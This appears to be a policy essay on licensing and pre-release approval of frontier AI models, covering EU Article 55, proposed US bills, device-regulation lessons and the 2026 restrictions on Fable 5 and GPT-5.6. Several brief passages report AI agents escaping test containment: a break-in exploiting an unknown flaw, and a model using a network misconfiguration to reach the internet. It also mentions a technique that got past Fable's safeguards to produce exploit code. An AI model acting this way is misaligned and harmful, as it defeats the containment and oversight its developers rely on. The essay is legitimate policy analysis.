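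However, drugmakers have a stronger reason than AI developers to submit to such a check. A drug earns almost nothing until the regulator approves it, so its maker needs to run trials that the regulator will accept. An AI model can be valuable without being sold, because its developer can use it to write software and speed up research on the next model. Being refused permission to sell the model therefore hurts its developer less, and the developer can keep using it where the regulator can't easily see. *Certified Safe* puts such unsanctioned internal use first among the problems that an approval system for AI would face.

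### The warning from medical devices

In the EU, most medical devices, such as pacemakers and breast implants, can be sold without a public authority's approval. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, which is usually a private company that the manufacturer chooses and pays. The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and, for the riskiest devices, the design of the product. If it finds that they meet the law's safety and performance requirements, it issues the certificate, and the manufacturer can sell the device throughout the EU. The certificate requirement is therefore a deployment gate, but the decision is usually made by a private company.

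The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, shows how prior approval can fail. For years PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its files, and it sold them to an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified its quality system. TÜV's inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance, so PIP could hide the industrial silicone. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusually high number of implants were rupturing. A French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

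In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV could therefore argue that it had done what the law required. However, a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

A public regulator might have been fooled too, since PIP set out to deceive its inspectors. But the FDA had inspected the factory in 2000, found serious faults in the production of a different PIP implant and sent the company a warning letter. It never approved PIP's implants. Unlike the FDA, TÜV had a commercial reason to keep PIP happy, because it was inspecting its own customer.

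The same weakness could affect the external evaluators in the Code of Practice, whom the provider also chooses and normally pays. PIP's certificate described one gel while its factory used another, and an AI company could show evaluators a different version of a model from the one it sells. The AI Office can guard against this by testing the released model, the equivalent of cutting open an implant. It would have to run these tests often and with little warning for companies to take the threat seriously.

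EU legislators responded to PIP with a stricter regulation, which has applied since May 2021. It requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to demand better clinical evidence, and it puts the bodies themselves under closer supervision. Many of them could not keep up with the extra work. By October 2022 they had received about 8,000 applications under the new rules and issued fewer than 2,000 certificates, and hospitals feared that they would run out of devices. In 2023 legislators gave manufacturers of many existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, so patients will wait up to 18 years after the scandal for the regulation's full protection.

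## What would a licence for advanced models require?

A licence is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. Legislators could require a company to have one to train an advanced AI model, to release it, or to operate as a developer of such models. They could also make release depend on a certificate from an independent or industry body. People who call for "licensing AI" often don't specify which of these they mean, although the designs control different dangers.

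| | Who decides? | Against what line? | At what moment? | What if the decision-maker is silent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to train | A public authority | A secure site, a plan for testing and containing the model, perhaps a cap on compute | Before a large training run | No training |
| Licence to release a model | A public authority, often using outside testers' evidence | Safety standards, or a balance of benefit and risk, for that model | Before release, perhaps before internal use | No release |
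| Licence for the company | A public authority | Competent risk management, testing and security | Before the company starts such work, with later inspections | A newcomer waits; a licensed company carries on |
| Certification | A private testing or industry body, usually under public supervision | Standards written by the state, the industry or the body itself | Usually before release | Release waits only if the law makes the certificate compulsory |

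In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed at a US Senate hearing that a new agency license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes that period and the later political turn against regulation. Support for regulation grew again in 2026. In May, Steve Bannon and dozens of other signatories asked the president to have the government vet potentially dangerous AI systems before release, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. By December, members of Congress had put forward three detailed plans under which the government could block a model.

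### Permission to train

Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made the case for controls before release in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and several ways to make companies comply. The strictest of these was requiring a licence to deploy a model or to develop one.

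When a company applies for a training licence, the model doesn't exist yet, so the authority can judge only the plan: how well the company will isolate its computers, when it will test the partly trained model, and which results would make it stop training. Nuclear regulation has long worked similarly. Under the traditional American procedure, a power company needs a permit to build a reactor and later a separate licence to run it.

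Inspecting the plan might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents exploited a flaw that nobody knew about. A licence condition requiring test environments to be cut off from the internet would have been more likely to prevent it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, reports that another internal OpenAI model used a network misconfiguration in September to get limited internet access. OpenAI has since described measures such as cutting off live internet access during training. Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation but considers rules on training security the least controversial of the current proposals.

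With a cap on compute, regulators would not have to judge the plan. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes that states agree on a maximum amount of computation and forbid anyone to develop a system that exceeds it. A fixed cap is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but as algorithms improve, developers can build steadily more capable models without exceeding it.

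The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would pause advanced development until a new federal agency could permit it. The agency would first need clear rules and "model review processes" for both development and deployment, according to Sanders and Casar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. If the agency did nothing, advanced development would remain paused across the field. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the agency would have cabinet rank.

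The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Its definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Read literally, that might include models already on sale. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A court would have trouble applying either test, and a company facing such penalties would want to know exactly which systems were banned.

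Lorica sees the same problem in proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process of building AI. It's unclear whether a ban would cover a developer who uses a coding agent to tidy up a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results.

### Permission to release

Among scholars of European law, the best-known licensing proposal is *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), by Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale. They propose "unlawfulness by default". A developer would first assess its own system. If the system was high-risk, the developer would have to apply to a public authority and show that the system was not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate. Malgieri and Pasquale object that a company that gets this wrong under EU law mostly risks a fine, and they argue that it should be barred from selling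 the system. They would apply licensing first to the most troubling practices of the largest firms.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, applied the idea to general-purpose models in *Safe before sale* (2023). It drew on the FDA's oversight of medicines and devices, and recommended approval gates at which the developer carries the burden of proof.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026 according to Targeted News Service, would write such a licence into American law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it a "full-on licensing regime" because a company could not release an advanced model without approval. Independent organisations would do the testing, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system.

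The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, internally or externally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of its research. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

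They rate SAFE as the strongest of the current bills, although MONITOR is closer to a pure licence. As they describe the bills, a model that meets SAFE's standards can go ahead unless the Commerce Secretary stops it, whereas MONITOR stops every covered model until somebody approves it. SAFE makes up for this by applying earlier, to models that a company uses only internally. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although emergency orders would be available almost immediately.

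On 4 December the Future of Life Institute proposed another version in a bill by Hamza Chaudhry, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. The institute cites the risks of cyberattacks, help with chemical and biological weapons, and AI that evades human control. The bill would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys systems that pose these risks, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. Because it covers use as well as deployment, it would apply to a model that a company runs only for its own research.

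A licence requires more than a duty to test. If the law only requires an independent test, a company can commission one, receive an alarming result and release the model anyway. To stop the release, the law must ban it or give an official or tester the power to refuse it. In its 2024 recommendations to the Senate, the Future of Life Institute called for licensure of the most advanced general-purpose systems, with the developer proving that a system was suitable for release. Auditors working for the government, or accredited by it, would have the authority to prohibit a release.

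### What would the authority measure a model against?

Under the July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the risk that remains. This resembles the test for medicines and requires officials to weigh benefits as well as dangers. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill still contains no binding federal safety standards.

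A model can pass the FRONTIER test even when releasing it later would be better. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and carries a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. It passes because the benefits exceed the expected loss of $10 billion. Suppose also that waiting six months for a better filter would cut the chance of damage to 1 in 500 and reduce the benefits by $4 billion. Waiting would raise the expected net benefit from $10 billion to $14 billion, but the earlier release would still pass. An authority would have to compare each release with the alternatives, not only with never releasing the model. It would also need probabilities that nobody can now estimate with much confidence.

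### Permission to be a developer

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that would license AI developers in a similar way to banks, which need a licence to operate but not their supervisor's approval for every loan. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would register with an independent oversight body. To keep their licence, they would have to maintain effective programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting.

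Those conditions are very close to the duties in Article 55. A company that doesn't meet its duties in the EU has broken the law and may be fined, whereas a company that doesn't meet the framework's conditions would have no right to operate.

A company licence suits frequent updates because a licensed developer can release a new version without applying again. For the same reason, it offers little protection when a competent company makes one bad decision. Revoking the licence could shut down a service that hospitals, banks and millions of individuals use every day, and the company would know how reluctant officials were to do that. The authority would need milder options, such as barring new releases while existing models stay available.

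Hawley and Blumenthal later proposed a narrower condition for release. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. One of its aims, in the text published by U.S. Congress, is to base regulatory decisions on empirical testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not deploy a covered model unless they complied. Release would thus depend on cooperating with the testers rather than on test results, so a developer could still release a model that had done badly. But officials would have the evidence before the model was released, which Article 55 doesn't guarantee.

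### A certificate from a private body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy describe the plan in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deployment in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

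FINRA is only loosely comparable to Hassabis's proposed body, which would examine individual models. FINRA is a private organisation whose role is closer to licensing companies. It admits firms, examines brokers and punishes misconduct, but it doesn't decide whether each new share or bond is safe to buy. The plan would also have to specify whether a developer may release a model if the 30 days end without a finding, or if the finding is bad.

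The Great American AI Act, another draft bill, would rely on several competing auditors. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), CAISI would receive $100 million a year and oversee "independent verification organizations" that audit developers. Large developers would also have to publish a safety report before deploying a new frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The state would license the auditors but not the developers. Periodic audits can show that a company follows its own rules, but a model released between audits may reach the public before an auditor has examined it.

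### Powers to stop a model without a licence

Several American proposals would let the government halt a model but leave the initial decision to the company. The "AI Kill Switch Act" would let the Department of Homeland Security order firms to shut down or slow dangerous models (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would combine such a power with a duty of care and override state AI laws.

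Anthropic's draft bill, which the company confirmed in October it was circulating, sets the most precise threshold. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. A spokesperson quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) stressed the draft's other duties, which include testing models, publishing findings, independent evaluation and security.

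Under this design the government has to prove danger, while under a licence the company has to prove safety. The difference is greatest when the evidence is poor. A model with a 2% chance of helping to kill 5,000 people has an expected toll of 100 lives, but a judge might reasonably find that no threat was "imminent". Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

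### Would a licence protect the companies it governs?

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that falling training costs would make licences unenforceable and that licensing would concentrate the market in a few firms. If many products then depended on a few models, a single flaw could affect all of them.

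The effect on competition depends on where the law sets its threshold. If an application costs €20 million, it adds 4% to the cost of a €500 million training run but doubles the cost of a €20 million one. Sponsors of American bills have therefore tried to exempt small developers. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), a Senate bill that would have created a federal review office, said that new requirements should not "bar new entrants". Rep. Obernolte's office defends the original FRONTIER Act by saying that it covers only developers that spend substantial amounts on AI research.

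Research spending is a better test than revenue for deciding which companies to exempt. The Great American AI Act would use revenue, with a threshold of $500 million. Under a revenue test, a start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could build one of the most dangerous models in the world and remain exempt. An exemption helps a small company only until it tries to catch up with the leaders, when it must go through the same process as they do. By then, however, it is spending so much on training that the licence is unlikely to be what stops it.

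Some critics suspect that large companies want licensing because it would keep competitors out. OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 is consistent with that suspicion. Anthropic's draft is evidence against it, because a company that wanted a strict licence to protect it from competitors would be unlikely to propose one of the weaker bills.

Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to answer. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They warn that public members' interests can shift over time, even on a board like FINRA's, where public members must outnumber industry ones. They would fund the safety specifications entirely from outside the industry and let AI companies pay only for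 shared testing equipment. Lorica prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation with independent standards and a long tradition of studying how products fail.

A public authority can also rely too heavily on the companies it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Two crashes then killed 346 people. The agency had the legal power to refuse certification, but not enough independent knowledge of the aircraft's flight-control software to see why it should. An AI authority would be in the same position if most of the people able to test advanced models worked for the developers. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would at least work for the government, but people who spend years inside a company can come to share its views, so regular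 rotation would help.

Objections about regulatory capture also apply to the present system. If companies can influence a regulator, they can presumably influence acceptance criteria that they write themselves. A coalition of organisations drew that conclusion in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for standards set by "the government, not AI companies" and for compulsory independent audits.

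### Slow decisions and cautious officials

How long a licence takes would depend largely on staffing. Suppose developers submit 60 models and major updates a year, and each review occupies ten specialists. If a review takes 30 days, the authority has about five open at once and needs 50 specialists. If a review takes ten months, as American medicine reviews do, the authority has 50 open and needs 500 specialists. The AI Office's whole safety unit has about 40 people, so it could not staff even the 30-day system today.

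A deadline for the authority's decision would prevent endless waiting, but the rules would also need to specify what happens if the authority misses it. If companies may then release the model, they gain from submitting more documents than the authority can review in time. If they may not, an understaffed authority in effect imposes a moratorium. A middle course would allow release to vetted customers after the deadline but prohibit general release until the authority decides.

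FDA officials are under pressure to be cautious because people blame them for harm but seldom for delay. That pressure would probably be weaker at an AI authority, because European firms would notice at once if their American competitors had a better model. The developer would complain, and so would politicians worried about falling behind. Officials might well face more pressure to approve than to refuse. If the authority had to publish its reasons, estimate the harm from delay and hear appeals quickly, it would be easier to see when it had been too strict or too lenient.

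### Foreign developers and open weights

A company can avoid a training licence by training elsewhere. A release licence is harder to avoid because it applies to any model sold in the market, wherever the developer is based. An American company that moved to Dubai would still need permission to sell in the EU.

A developer could also decide not to sell in the EU. Meta withheld a new Llama model from the EU in 2024 and blamed the unpredictable regulatory environment. But a large market can evidently make a company change its product. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI made changes and returned within a month. The block disrupted work, however, and didn't keep determined users away. Kreitmeir and Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about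 half in the first two working days and then recovered, while people turned to tools that get round internet blocks.

The argument for a licence is strongest for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them after release. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill therefore counts open-source release as deployment. But a licence is also hardest to enforce for these models, because a developer with no business in the EU can publish weights on a foreign website. The licence would then restrict law-abiding developers while their least cooperative competitor continued to release models.

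That is a good reason to seek agreements with other countries, as the Sanders-Casar bill directs the US government to do, but a weaker reason to have no licence at all. Most of the strongest models come from a few companies with a lot to lose in Europe, and delaying the spread of a dangerous ability gives others time to prepare for it. An authority could also consider how much an open model adds to what people can already download, and concentrate on the models that add most.

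### What would have to change in EU law?

A licence would require a new rule in Article 55 prohibiting providers from placing a model with systemic risk on the market until the Commission has decided that the model meets a stated condition. Only the European Parliament and the Council could add this rule, acting on a proposal from the Commission. The Commission can adjust technical details such as the compute threshold by itself, but the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for legislators. The Code of Practice can't impose the prohibition because companies are free not to sign it.

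The timetable would also have to change. Providers must already notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Legislators could make that notice the start of an application. Providers, who may now submit the Model Report on release day or later, would have to submit it weeks before release and include the test results. The law would have to state how long the Commission has to decide, what happens if it doesn't respond in time, and which updates need a fresh decision. If legislators wanted to cover training or internal use, they would also have to narrow the Act's exemption for research and development.

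The hardest part to draft would be the condition for granting a licence. If the law required only "acceptable risk", the Commission would have to make the political choice that Palumbo thinks legislators must make themselves. Legislators could instead set limits for a few named dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and let the Commission update the test methods.

A company licence would require fewer new rules, since legislators could turn the existing duties in Article 55 into conditions for operating. The AI Office would examine a developer's Framework and security once, before the developer's first release, and could suspend the licence later. A small staff could manage this more easily than judging every model.

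Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal is the closest to a plan for licensing advanced models in the EU, but it covers high-risk systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed approval gates for general-purpose models in the month negotiators agreed on the Act. No EU institution appears to have proposed prior approval under Article 55 since then. Both the Commission's ethics advisers and the open letter of November 2026 called for enforcing the existing law instead.

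## What has pre-release review in the United States shown?

The Trump administration restricted two advanced AI models while members of Congress were still drafting licensing bills. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to pull Fable 5 three days after release, then persuaded OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers known to officials. Throughout, it denied that AI companies need anyone's permission to release a model. These cases are the closest the United States has come to a deployment gate for general-purpose models, but both restrictions took place between 12 June and 9 July.

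### An order that rules out licensing

In January 2025 President Trump revoked a Biden-era requirement that AI companies share safety test results with the government. His administration became more cautious in 2026, after Anthropic built Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release and gave access to only a handful of organisations.

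Trump was due to sign an order on such models on 21 May but cancelled the event. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Manila Bulletin, 2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and industry leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other outsiders got it, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed version allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

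Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive the model, and officials help choose those partners. The aim is to let hospitals, banks and utilities find and fix their weaknesses before attackers have the same tools.

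The order is much narrower than Article 55. Its benchmark covers only cyber abilities, which fall under one of the four risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must examine. The NSA's threshold determines which models officials look at, but the order sets no conditions for release. Under Section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

### Fable comes off the market

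Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June as a version of its newest Mythos model with strong safeguards for general use. On 12 June it received a government letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

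The government didn't publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs an export licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. The act isn't well suited to a dispute about software flaws. A company has little chance of overturning such an order in court, because Congress exempted most decisions under the act from ordinary judicial review.

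Nearly everything known about the technical dispute comes from Anthropic. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could also write the exploit code. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that withdrawing models over such narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

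Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when it ordered the restriction.

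On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, citing an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reports. Another developer could not learn from either phrase what it would have to do. Anthropic had meanwhile promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside official testers, and computing power for joint research. Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

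The government had already had a chance to find the problem. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AISI and private organisations. Those tests either missed the Amazon technique or covered behaviour that nobody considered dangerous. Defenders of Article 55 can fairly argue that some evidence emerges only after release, as it did here, and that a provider's duties should therefore continue.

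### GPT-5.6 waits for its wider launch

The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had pre-emptively asked an American AI company to restrict a release. OpenAI hadn't planned to limit the general-use model in this way, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*.

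On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to a small group of customers instead. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI shared customers' names with the government and received feedback on them. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders.

CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a source who said on 7 July that OpenAI had received a "green light" for the general launch, which followed two days later. It also quotes a White House official who disputed the term, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their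 models.

That description of the law was correct, but OpenAI had good reason to comply with the request. Two weeks earlier, the government had taken a competitor's best model off the market with one letter. OpenAI delayed the general launch by 13 days, and nobody knows what officials would have done if it had refused.

During those 13 days, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, told the *Financial Times*, "There will not be an FDA for AI." He said a central agency that made developers hire lawyers before each release would put "sand in the gears", according to a summary of the interview in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Krishnan was rejecting a permanent agency with formal procedures, and his argument applies less clearly to informal requests, which can delay a model just as long.

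### A framework that outsiders can't read

By late July the administration was close to finishing the voluntary framework that the June order called for. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework would cover, how the reviews would work and whether companies could really decline. On 4 August officials presented the framework at the White House to more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies agreed to it.

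According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Unlike Article 55, it excludes open models. This is convenient for their developers, but it exempts the models for which a check before release matters most.

The administration decided not to publish the framework. The June order classifies only the benchmarking process, but a White House official told Axios that unclassified information isn't necessarily for everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Companies outside the meeting may not volunteer for a review they know so little about (Semafor, *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). A coalition from the left and right called for publication in September (Stan,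 *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, CBS News reported, and the White House does not appear to have published it by early December.

Gao Ya (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported in August that the White House had named no single official to be in charge. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick led the work together. Five Democratic senators had asked the White House to state its criteria for assessing models and to justify the restrictions on Anthropic.

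### American officials first

In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Politico reported the request on 24 September and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the review had become routine, although companies may formally decline it.

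Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to the models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The restriction evidently wasn't permanent for all models, since AISI published results for two of OpenAI's Astra models on 1 December. But AISI had helped to test Fable before its launch, and results that arrive after a launch can't influence the decision to launch.

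The request could also affect Europe. The Code of Practice normally requires independent testing before release, and a US review that takes up to 30 days leaves other testers less time unless the company postpones its launch. A model that only American organisations may use isn't on the EU market, so Article 55 may not apply to it until the US government allows a wider release.

### Was this licensing?

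Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the voluntary programme had become a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". His main complaint was that nobody, including the officials who would give approval, knew what a company had to do to get it.

Ball also objected to the cost of delay. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he explains that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, OpenAI's 13-day wait took up about a tenth of it, although the company could sell to the approved customers in the meantime.

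Ball had a personal interest in the dispute. He had announced on 18 June that he would join OpenAI in July to lead a policy team (Ball, 2026, *That Untravell'd World*), and he published his criticism on the day OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6. But his point about secret criteria doesn't depend on his impartiality, because the White House chose not to publish the framework. Others without that connection reached similar conclusions. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the arrangement "a backdoor licensing regime", and Jessica Ji of CSET told Gao that companies could not realistically refuse once the White House saw a security risk.

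One argument for the reviews is that they could start quickly, when Congress had passed no law on frontier models and models with dangerous hacking abilities were already arriving. According to Reuters, officials hoped that early access would reveal threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse before the public had the tools. Some evidence suggests that the talks changed the models. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". His praise is weak evidence, because he gave no details and needed these officials' goodwill for his next release. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable is a more definite improvement, though it solved a problem that Anthropic considered minor.

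GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in the same month as its general launch. That doesn't prove that CAISI tested it badly, since the break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing rather than through a customer's misuse.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The Commerce Department | OpenAI in law, but at the White House's request | The company; the NSA's director decides which models are covered |
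| Against what published line? | None | None | None; the threshold for coverage is classified |
| At what moment? | Three days after release | Before the general launch | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| What did silence mean? | The model stayed unavailable to foreigners | OpenAI waited, though no law required it | On paper, the company may go ahead |

### Can any state block a release?

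California, New York and Illinois took an approach much closer to Article 55. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Singer and colleagues credit the law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

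California can't refuse a release under this law, but it can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own published framework. A company that released a model in breach of its own stopping rule could face such a penalty. A signatory of the Code that did the same would break its commitment under Measure 4.2. But $1 million is trivial for a large developer and far below the maximum fine under the AI Act.

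New York came closer to a binding limit in 2025, when its legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill required no approval, so it resembled the substantive reading of Article 55. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The Illinois framework appears to follow the same design, so none of the three states seems to have the power to stop a model before release.

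The state laws make more information public than the EU regime does, since signatories of the Code publish even summaries of their frameworks only where necessary. But laws of this kind depend on what companies choose to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026. It suggests that uncertainty about which incidents the Act covers may contribute to under-reporting.

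### Duties without a gate, or a gate without criteria?

The EU imposes duties without a pre-release gate, although signatories promise to apply criteria of their own. In the United States, GPT-5.6 faced a gate without written criteria for 13 days, but the other cases fit that description less well. Fable was already on sale, so the Commerce Department's order was closer to the AI Office's withdrawal power under Article 93. After that order, the export licence was a legal gate, but only for one company's models and foreign users. The August framework lets a company release its model once the review period ends, whatever officials have found. The classified benchmark contains some written criteria, but they determine which models get a review.

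The American experience supports the idea that a threat of withdrawal can work like a requirement for prior approval. OpenAI accepted a restriction it hadn't planned, soon after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Commission's powers have a clearer legal basis and cover more dangers, but it has publicly used only its power to request information, so developers have less reason to fear those powers. One forceful decision might change that, though perhaps with less effect than in the United States, because American developers depend on their own government in ways they don't depend on the Commission.

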